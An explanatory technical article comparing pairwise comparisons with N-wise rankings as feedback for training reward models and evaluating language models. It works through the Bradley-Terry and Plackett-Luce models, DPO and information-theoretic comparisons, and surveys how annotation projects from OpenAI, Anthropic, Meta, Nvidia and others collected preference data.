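# Pairwise comparison and N-wise ranking as feedback for training and evaluating language models

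## What the two protocols ask and how the answers are used

Pairwise comparison and N-wise ranking are two ways of collecting feedback on a language model's responses. In a pairwise comparison, a person (the annotator) sees two responses to the same request (the prompt) and says which is better or, where the interface allows it, declares a tie. In an N-wise ranking, the annotator ranks N responses (at least three) to the same prompt from best to worst. Both methods produce relative feedback, meaning that the annotator compares responses with each other and doesn't grade them individually. AI developers use this feedback to train their models, and developers and outside testers use it to find out which of several models is best. An AI model can also take the annotator's place, in which case it is called an AI judge.

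A ranking compares more responses per prompt than a single comparison does. But it requires annotators to read more and make finer distinctions, and it needs a more demanding statistical model, so it is not obvious which format makes better use of annotators' time.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old", and there are four responses. Response A explains in three plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B is just as accurate but is a page long and doesn't explain its technical terms. Response C wrongly attributes the colour to reflections from the sea. Response D is a pleasant poem about the sky that doesn't explain its colour.

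A single pairwise comparison might show the annotator A and B. If the annotator picks A, we learn only that A is better than B, and C and D remain unranked.

Comparing every pair of four responses takes 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons. Different annotators may make them on different days, and the answers may be inconsistent. Even one person can prefer A to B for its brevity, B to D for its content, and D to A because they like D's poem. Without ties, six comparisons have 64 possible sets of answers, of which only 24 match a ranking from best to worst.

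In a best-only choice, the annotator sees all four responses and picks the best. Picking A shows that A beats B, C and D, but not how those three compare. In a full ranking, the annotator must also order those three, which means deciding whether a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. The resulting order, say A, B, C, D, gives a preference for all six pairs and rules out cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

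| What the annotator does | Separate tasks | Possible answers, without ties | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 1 | 2 | 1 of 6 |
| All six pairwise comparisons | 6 | 64 | 6 of 6, possibly in a circle |
| Best-only choice | 1 | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Full ranking | 1 | 24 | 6 of 6, always consistent |

The six comparisons in the last row come from a single ranking. Because they overlap, they provide less information than six independent judgments.

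In practice, annotators often do more than choose the better response. For the evaluations in *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators saw one prompt and two responses in shuffled order. They first scored each response from 1 to 5, could then mark common faults, and finally chose among five answers: A much better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, B much better. Cohere ignored the difference between "much" and "slightly" when counting wins. Keeping the difference did not change the order of the models, but the finer options made annotators more confident in their answers.

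Papers use these terms differently. They often write K instead of N. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use "K-wise comparison" to mean a full ranking of K responses, the kind of data OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. "Ranking" sometimes means a choice between two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts "rankings" with "ratings", and its main example of a ranking is a five-point scale between response A and response B.

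### Why not simply ask for scores?

Annotators can instead grade each response by itself. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual objection that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer. Annotators also use scales differently. One may give a 3 where another gives a 4, so an average score mixes the quality of the response with the habits of whoever graded it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings under both protocols. Agreement between experts, measured from 0 to 1 by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for orders built from pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for orders built from scores. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap persisted when the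 researchers equalised the number of judgments.

Scores are more reliable when a project averages them over several raters per response rather than relying on one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants scored how well captions fitted images, and their average tracked the reference ratings even though individuals disagreed considerably. Seeing the alternatives together also seems to help in itself. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators who marked errors in one translation at a time treated competing translations inconsistently, and attributed this to the lack of explicit comparison.

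Some questions do not suit comparison. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators had to choose the more reasonable of two replies, but they struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently. To them, a reply either made sense in the conversation or did not, so the researchers switched to a yes/no question.

### Training and evaluation

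In training, developers most often use relative judgments to build a reward model, which can give any response a numerical score. As Lambert describes it, they usually start with a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust a second language model, the one users will talk to, so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a separate reward model.

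Evaluation tests whole AI systems. On the public leaderboard Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users compare responses from two models and can vote for either one or a tie, and the votes are used to rank the models. Developers also run private versions with paid annotators, as Cohere did. Both kinds of evaluation can use an AI judge. Lambert reprints the instructions from an early example, the chat test MT-Bench. The judge receives a question and two answers, is told to ignore their order and length, and must write a short explanation before choosing A, B or a tie. AI judges also supply training data, mainly because human judgments are expensive.

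### The Bradley-Terry model

Both uses need a way to turn a pile of answers of the form "A is better than B" into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response i a score r_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

Suppose A has a score of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. Then exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, and the chance of preferring A to C is 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(r_i) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

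In practice, people use the model to estimate scores from answers. If annotators prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(73/27), or about 1. A single answer gives only the direction of the difference, because its size is estimated from how often annotators choose B instead. If they chose A all 100 times, no finite difference would fit best.

A reward model is trained with the same formula. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, and the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is −log(0.73) = 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push A's score up and B's down. The reward model computes its score from the text, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.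 *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaderboards use the formula differently, giving each competing language model a single score that summarises its performance over many prompts.

DPO takes one more step of algebra, which Zhao sets out in full. Suppose a language model has the highest reward it can get after paying the penalty for drifting from its starting point, and let β be the price of drift. One can then work backwards from the model's behaviour to the reward it must have been following:

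r(response) = β × log(probability now / probability at the start) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels out of the difference, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula uses. DPO puts this implied difference into the loss above. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied difference is 0.1 × log(4) = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the preferred response wins. The loss is still far from zero, so training keeps widening the difference.

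### Rankings as repeated choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to N responses by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all N, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over everything still available. With the responses numbered in their ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

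P(1, then 2, …, then N) = [exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_N))] × [exp(r_2) / (exp(r_2) + … + exp(r_N))] × … × [exp(r_(N−1)) / (exp(r_(N−1)) + exp(r_N))].

If A, B and C have the same scores as before, the chance that A is ranked first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665. This is also the probability that an annotator asked only for the best of the three would choose A. Once A is placed, the chance that B is ranked above C is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The remaining response takes last place. The probability of the full ranking A, B, C, which matches the order of their scores, is the product of the two, 0.486. If annotators ranked at random, it would be one in six.

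When N is 2, the product has only one factor, exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The two models also give the same probability for any pair within a longer ranking. For example, three of the six possible orders of A, B and C place A above B: ABC (probability 0.486), ACB (0.179) and CAB (0.066). These probabilities add up to 0.731, which is also the probability that A beats B in a direct comparison, so adding C doesn't change it.

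That agreement rests on Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Fang and colleagues note that critics often find the axiom too restrictive, and that researchers keep using it largely because it makes the mathematics manageable. Their survey also gives a more psychological interpretation of the model, in which each response makes an impression equal to its true score plus random noise, and the annotator ranks the responses by these impressions. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the resulting rankings have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

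These models are much older than language models. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Thurstone's work on paired comparison dates from 1927, Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in a 1928 study of chess, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce stated his axiom in 1959. *The Analysis of Permutations* (Plackett, 1975) defined a probability distribution over every ordering of a set of objects and applied it to voting data, among other things.

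### Why the best response may still be bad

Adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C leaves every probability above unchanged. In a pairwise comparison, the 100 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In a ranking, it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 could therefore belong to three excellent explanations of the sky or to three useless ones, and ranking ten responses instead of three would not show which.

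Zhao proves that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted answer. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is thus not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that a reward model's scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons, even though the model applies one scoring function to all prompts. If annotators have only compared poems with poems and code with code, their answers don't determine how a good poem should score against good code.

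A response can win a comparison without being good. Lambert points out that the chosen response in training data is often not correct, only clearer or less wrong than the rejected one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies a common use of reward models, in which a system writes several responses and returns the one with the highest score. On hard prompts, this may return the least bad of several poor responses. In the paper's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of responses per prompt grew from 1 to 32.

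Any solution has to add some information that is not relative. Rho and Lee let annotators reject all the responses and fix the score of that option at zero. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often annotators choose it to how often they reject everything. If they choose A 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, A scores log(3) = 1.1. With the percentages reversed, A scores −1.1, and a negative score means the response is not good enough. A system that used this cut-off to withhold weak responses let through 70% fewer unacceptable ones, though the test was narrow and based on the sentiment of film reviews. Zhao and colleagues used ratings instead, and anchored the pairwise results to the scores of the paintings on which experts agreed most. Two methods of converting comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results. Without the anchors,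 the average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.157 to 0.282.

One fixed point is enough for the Bradley-Terry model, because its formula already sets the unit of measurement. More flexible reward models need more than one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that learns both an average score for each response and how much opinions of it vary. The paper proves that comparisons alone fix neither the zero point nor the unit of this model's scores. Two reference levels of absolute quality are enough to fix both.

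Developers have sometimes discarded this kind of information after annotators supplied it. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could choose the label "Neither response is valid", but Rho and Lee note that Nvidia used the label only to decide which samples to exclude.

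## What real annotation projects collected

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI's annotators first picked the best of four texts, then compared two, and later ranked four to nine. Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia settled on having annotators compare two responses and rate how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Developers often dropped or merged annotators' answers before training, so the reward model learned from less information than the annotators had supplied.

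### From four texts to two

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers from the data company Scale AI saw a text with four outputs and returned the number of the best one, with no option to declare a tie. The researchers showed four outputs to spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt over more options. They had also tried absolute scores, but people gave them inconsistently. The style tasks needed only 5,000 of these choices, while the summarisation models used 60,000.

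The loss uses a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model. If responses A, B and C keep their earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, and D has a score of −1, the chance that A wins is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 0.37) = 0.64. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log(0.64) = 0.44.

Agreement was modest, partly because the outputs came from a single model and so were often very similar. On sentiment and Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other on which output to pick about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

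OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used pairs. Without seeing the original post, labelers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The loss used only the winner, not the confidence rating. The paper lists larger batches of comparisons and closer contact with the labelers as changes from the 2019 project meant to improve the data, but it does not list the move from four texts to two as one of these changes.

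Researchers on this project agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. Guessing between two options already gives 50% agreement, so this is less of an improvement on the earlier 60% than it appears. OpenAI usually paid for one judgment per pair so it could cover more pairs, even though the most common answer of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time and a single answer only 72%. Low-confidence answers improved the reward model less than confident ones, but including them still helped, though several later projects discarded such answers.

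### How InstructGPT used rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written requests. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether their rankings of responses matched the researchers' rankings. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. Users of OpenAI's API wrote four fifths of them, and the contractors wrote the rest.

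Labelers first scored each response on its own from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered a list of yes/no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses to the prompt, and the interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The reward model's loss uses only the order, not the scores, and the researchers dropped tied pairs. For example, if a labeler ranked A first, tied B and C for second, and put D last, five of the six pairs remained.

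The InstructGPT labelers had read and graded all nine texts before they ranked them, which matters when citing InstructGPT as evidence that people can rank nine texts.

Ouyang and colleagues say they showed four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. But the extra pairs led to overfitting when the researchers pooled the pairs from all prompts and shuffled them. In a single pass through the data, the reward model learned the particular examples instead of patterns that applied to new ones.

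The cause was repetition. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling separates those pairs, so one pass through the data can update the model on the same text eight times. The pairs also overlap, as noted earlier. This reward model was sensitive to repetition, and training it for several passes quickly worsened its predictions on new data.

The researchers solved the problem by keeping all pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. Training adjusts the model once per batch of examples. InstructGPT's batches held 64 prompts, with up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The reward model scored each response once and used that score for all its pairs, so each response affected one adjustment instead of eight. This also saved computing time, because nine responses need nine evaluations rather than a new one for each of the 36 pairs.

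The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × the sum of log σ(r_winner − r_loser),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the Bradley-Terry probability for a score difference of d. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the ranking A, B, C, D, three pairs differ by 1 and contribute 0.313 each, two differ by 2 and contribute 0.127 each, and one differs by 3 and contributes 0.049. The average is 0.21. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would have six times as many terms as a prompt with four, and would pull on the model accordingly.

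InstructGPT split its rankings into pairs and did not use the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Grouping the pairs from each ranking together changed only when the model trained on them. Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved validation accuracy" over shuffling the same pairs, but give no figure. Because both methods used the same rankings, the result doesn't show whether 33,000 rankings taught the model more than the separate comparisons the same labelers could have made in the same time.

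### Two responses and a strength of preference

A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked, so a typical chat yielded about four comparisons. For most of the data, workers chose the more helpful response, but in sessions where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons.

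The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest available rating and treated all the others as equal wins, which left no ties in the data. In its account of the data collection, Anthropic says it chose dialogue because people find it familiar and intuitive, but doesn't explain why it showed two responses. The company did not filter workers by their agreement with anyone else, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for noise. Its own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

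In *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the language models of that name, Meta explains that it chose pairwise comparison because this let it collect the most diverse set of prompts. Annotators wrote a prompt, received responses from two variants of the model, and had to pick one. They then rated the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons this way.

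Meta, unlike Anthropic, included the strength of preference in the loss. It subtracted a margin from the difference between the two scores, with larger margins for stronger preferences. Suppose the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 reduces the difference to zero and raises the loss to −log(0.5) = 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that the margin could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart.

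The strength labels also show that a forced choice can carry little information when the two responses are similar. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice in 80.7% of pairs where one response was labeled "significantly better". Its accuracy fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the weakest category, which is only slightly above chance. Some of that decline may reflect a weak reward model, but annotators also agreed with each other less on similar pairs.

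*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators still compared two responses and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. Meta dropped the margin it had used in the loss a year earlier because it helped less as the dataset grew, and trained only on pairs where the winner was "better" or "significantly better".

Meta also obtained some three-way rankings without asking anyone to rank three responses. After choosing between two responses, annotators could improve the chosen one by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix. The edited version ranked above the chosen response, which ranked above the rejected one. This requires some writing, but the annotator has only two unfamiliar texts to read. In training, Meta placed the prompt and all its responses in a single row, which was more efficient than scoring them in separate rows and no less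 accurate.

### Rankings and pairs in open datasets

For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a well-known open dataset, volunteers wrote the conversations, including the assistant's replies, and ranked competing replies to the same message. The rules forbade contributors from pasting in unedited text from ChatGPT, so the ranked replies were meant to be human writing. The other projects in this section mostly compared the output of models.

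Nectar's creators collected answers from seven language models to each prompt and used GPT-4 as the judge to rank them. Seven answers make 21 pairs, which matches the totals of 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons in *Starling-7B*, a Finxter blog post about the project. The developers used Nectar to train a reward model, which they then used to train the chat model Starling-7B. Zhu and Jiao, who had written the theoretical paper on "K-wise" comparisons with Jordan, are among the five developers listed on the model card, which a user reposted on Hugging Face as *Starling LM 7B alpha 3.0bpw h6 exl2*.

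Starling's developers trained its reward model with the method from that theory, a K-wise maximum likelihood estimator, according to PromptLayer's catalogue page for the model, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*. The estimator uses a joint ranking loss. For the ranking A, B, C, D above, this loss multiplies the probabilities of three successive choices, 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.31, and takes the negative logarithm, 1.16. Ziegler and colleagues used only the first of the three factors.

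An AI judge makes seven-way rankings cheap, but the reward model learns the judge's mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model or AI judge must pick the better of two responses. They add that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. GPT-4 also gave Starling-7B its headline result, 8.09 on MT-Bench, so the same model supplied both the training signal and the score.

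Nvidia used human annotators and the same procedure to collect two open datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference (9,125 pairs) and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference (40,476 pairs). Three to five annotators judge each pair independently and write a sentence or two to explain their choice. They can call either response slightly better, better or much better, or use the "neither response is valid" label mentioned earlier, but they can't mark a tie.

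Ties still appear when Nvidia combines the annotators' answers. It gives each answer a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), keeps the three answers that agree most, and rounds their average. If two annotators find the second response slightly better and one finds the first slightly better, the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues publish these pairs as ties but leave them out of reward-model training. They remove a pair altogether if any annotator finds neither response valid, or if the three closest answers are more than two points apart.

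These filters make the published agreement hard to compare with other projects' figures. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues credit part of this to removing outlying answers and disputed pairs, whereas OpenAI's 73% agreement figure included disputed pairs.

Strength labels can also depend on who organises the work. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and their answers cluster around "better" in either direction. Another company, Translated, supplied the annotators for prompts in languages other than English, and their combined answers cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. If the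 first explanation is right, the same label from the two companies does not indicate the same strength of preference.

Researchers haven't settled whether the loss should use strength of preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data. The best version multiplied the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. It reached 92.7% on RewardBench, against 91.5% for the version that ignored strength, and also beat the version with a margin like Meta's. A gap of 1.2 points on one benchmark is small, and Wang and colleagues now consider RewardBench both too easy and flawed. The result may also be compatible with Meta's decision to drop the margin. Nvidia had fewer than 10,000 pairs and Meta had over a million, and knowing the strength of each preference probably helps most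 when pairs are scarce.

### What projects collect in 2025 and 2026

Recent datasets still use pairs but have changed who judges them. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts and work experience in software engineering for code. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, but we can't tell from this how many responses those specialists see at a time. Cohere's evaluations of Command A, described earlier, also used pairs.

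*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI judgments. The AI judges receive the human annotators' guideline without its passages on consulting language models. For judges that can't browse, the passages on searching the web are also removed. Each judge sees up to eight labelled pairs before judging a new one. The first AI judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and the project later replaced the weaker models. One practical advantage of using pairs is that people and AI judges answer the same question, so the labelled examples fit both. Saving human effort can't be the reason for using pairs here, because an AI judge can read a list of responses without getting tired.

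A dataset from October 2026 has the tie option that Nvidia's lacks. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants compared two responses on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers kept 821 of 972 judgments, from 87 participants, and had people repeat 75 comparisons in a second session. Participants preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of the repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when their first answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". With so few repeats, this difference could be due to chance, but Meta's results differ in the same direction. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

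The reward model chapter in Lambert's textbook (29 November 2026 edition) reflects this practice. It begins with Bradley-Terry training on pairs and lists the K-wise loss and balancing several comparisons per prompt among the variants.

| Project | Year | Responses per task | Tie or strength option | What the loss used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | 2019 | 4, best-only choice | None | One choice among four |
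| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | 2 | Nine-point confidence scale | Winner of each pair |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 4 to 9, ranked | Ties | All untied pairs, averaged per prompt |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 2 | Strength | Winner, without the weakest preferences |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 | Four strengths, no tie | Winner, with a margin for strength |
| Nectar and Starling | 2023 | 7, ranked by GPT-4 | None recorded | Whole ranking |
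| Llama 3 | 2024 | 2, sometimes with an edited third | Four strengths, no tie | Order, upper two strengths only |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 2 | Three strengths, "neither valid" | Winner, weighted by strength in the best version |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 2 | Three strengths, "neither valid" | Pairs that did not average to a tie |

### Time per prompt against number of prompts

Only three of these projects clearly explain why they chose the number of responses they showed. Ziegler and colleagues showed more responses to get more out of each prompt that a labeler had read, and Ouyang and colleagues did so to collect comparisons faster. Meta showed fewer so that it could collect more prompts.

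How much extra reading a larger set of responses requires depends heavily on the task. Meta's report on Llama 2 lists average lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words) for its own data and for OpenAI's summary data. In the summary data, the prompt has 336 tokens and each response 35, so going from two responses to four adds only 17% to the reading. In Meta's chats, the latest prompt has 31 tokens and each response 234, so going from two to four adds 94%. On these figures, summarisation suits larger sets much better than chat does. Yet OpenAI reduced the number of responses to two for summaries and used up to nine for InstructGPT's more varied requests.

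Meta's argument is about how to use a fixed amount of annotators' reading time. Suppose annotators have time to read 7,200 responses. Pairs would cover 3,600 prompts with one comparison each, while rankings of nine would cover 800 prompts and imply 36 comparisons each, or 28,800 in total. Which is better depends on how much a reward model gains from a new prompt compared with more pairs on an old one, and on how much longer ranking nine responses takes than reading them. Meta did not test this. Its report calls other formats "worth considering" and leaves them for future work.

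## How much a ranking tells compared with separate pairs

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings carry richer information than pairs, and one can calculate how much richer under the Plackett-Luce model. For the reading budget described above, rankings of nine imply eight times as many comparisons as separate pairs provide, but most of the difference comes from counting the same information more than once. If the nine responses are equally good and annotators follow the model, one ranking is worth about 12 separate comparisons instead of 36, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 2.7.

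### Counting the possible answers

Four responses have 24 possible rankings, and N responses have N! = N × (N−1) × … × 1. Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits, where one bit is the information from a yes/no question with equally likely answers. A ranking of N responses therefore carries at most log2(N!) bits, which is about 4.6 for four responses and 18.5 for nine. Separate comparisons of every pair could carry up to 6 bits for four responses and 36 for nine.

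A ranking of three items carries the maximum of log2(6) = 2.58 bits only when all six orders are equally likely. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the order ABC occurs almost half the time, and a ranking carries 1.96 bits on average.

Not all of these bits are about quality. If A and B are equally good, the annotator's choice between them is random. It carries a full bit because it is unpredictable, but either answer pushes the estimated difference away from its true value of zero. The bit count is only an upper limit on what a ranking can reveal about scores. Comparing the two formats properly requires measuring how precisely the answers determine those scores.

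### Why the implied pairs overlap

In a ranking, the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also above C, so that third pair adds no information.

The pairs derived from one ranking also share errors. In the noisy-impression interpretation described earlier, an annotator who ranks four responses forms four impressions and derives all six pairs from them. If the annotator underrates A, it may lose to B, C and D. In six separate comparisons, the annotators form twelve impressions, including a new one of A for each of its three comparisons. If the responses are equally good, A has a one-in-three chance of ranking above both B and C, compared with a one-in-four chance of beating both in separate comparisons.

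*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) gives an example from outside language models, in which researchers rank twelve optimisation algorithms by their results on test problems. Comparing every pair separately eight times takes 528 comparisons and 1,056 runs. Ranking all twelve on eight problems gives the same number of comparisons from only 96 runs. Because these comparisons share runs, they provide less information than 528 separate ones. If the algorithms are equally good, the formula derived below shows that they are worth about 142 separate comparisons, about three times the 48 that 96 runs would otherwise provide.

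### The value of one ranking

Fisher information measures how precisely the scores can be estimated from the answers. For a single answer, it is the variance of the slope of the answer's log-probability as the score changes, which is roughly how much the answer shifts the estimated score up or down.

Suppose an annotator picks the best of m equally good responses, so that each has a 1/m chance. Under Plackett-Luce, the log-probability of the choice is the chosen response's score minus log(exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_m)). Its slope with respect to one response's score is 1 − 1/m if the annotator picks that response and −1/m otherwise. The variance of this slope is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), and the sum over all m responses is 1 − 1/m. For a pair, the sum is 1/2. A best-only choice is therefore worth

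(1 − 1/m) / (1/2) = 2(m − 1)/m

separate comparisons. For four responses this is 1.5, and it never exceeds 2 however many responses the annotator sees, because the losers stay unranked. A single number is enough to describe the exchange rate because the responses are equally good and the separate comparisons cover all pairs evenly, so neither format favours particular pairs.

A full ranking is a series of these choices. With four responses, picking the best is worth 1.5 comparisons, picking the best of the remaining three is worth 1.33, and ordering the last two is worth 1. The total is 3.83. For N responses, the sum is

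2(N − H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This is the value of a ranking to a joint ranking loss. Splitting the ranking into pairs gets a little less out of it. In the split loss, the pull on A's score depends on how many pairs A wins. In a ranking of four equally good responses, A is equally likely to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 pairs, which gives a variance of 1.25. In three separate comparisons, A's wins are three coin tosses, with a variance of 0.75. The overlap therefore multiplies the variance of the pull by 1.67, or by (N + 1)/3 in general. Dividing the number of implied pairs by this factor gives the value of a split ranking:

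[N(N − 1)/2] / [(N + 1)/3] = 3N(N − 1) / (2(N + 1)).

| Responses | Maximum bits | Implied pairs | Worth with joint loss | Worth after splitting | Worth of best-only choice | Lost by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 4% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 | 6% |
| 7 | 12.3 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 1.71 | 11% |
| 9 | 18.5 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.78 | 12.5% |

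The "worth" columns are measured in separate comparisons. By this measure, Nectar's rankings of seven imply 3.8 million pairs but are worth about 1.6 million separate comparisons.

*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) derives variance formulas for all three methods that also cover unequal scores and rankings of different lengths. When all scores are equal, these formulas reduce to the ones above. In the paper's simulations, the standard deviation of the split estimates was "just slightly larger" than that of the joint ones. This is consistent with the table, since 6% less information widens a standard error by only 3%, and 12.5% less widens it by 7%. For very long rankings, the information lost by splitting approaches 25%.

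The joint loss gains its advantage by treating first and last place differently, whereas the split loss treats them symmetrically. With four equally good responses, the joint loss pulls the first-place score up by 0.75 and the last-place score down by 1.08. This helps because, under Plackett-Luce, coming last is stronger evidence than coming first. If real annotators don't behave that way, the extra 6% or 12.5% may not appear.

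### How much extra noise a ranking can absorb

Ranking four responses takes as much reading as two separate comparisons, not counting the prompt. The ranking gives as much information as 3.83 comparisons, or 1.92 times as much as the two pairs. Ranking nine responses takes as much reading as 4.5 pairs and gives 2.74 times the information. For N responses the ratio is 4(1 − H_N/N), where H_N is the Nth harmonic number, and it approaches 4 as N grows.

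*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derived the same limit in a different way. It proved a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimate, and for a fixed number of items read, that bound is four times as high for pairs as for very long rankings. The paper also simulated rankings of 1,024 items, split into groups of various sizes. Going from the longest rankings to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all items were equally good and about sixfold when their scores ranged from −2 to 2, so assuming equal quality does not overstate the advantage of rankings here. The increase was larger for items of mixed quality probably partly because many random pairs have an obvious winner, while a long ranking also compares each item with others close to it in quality.

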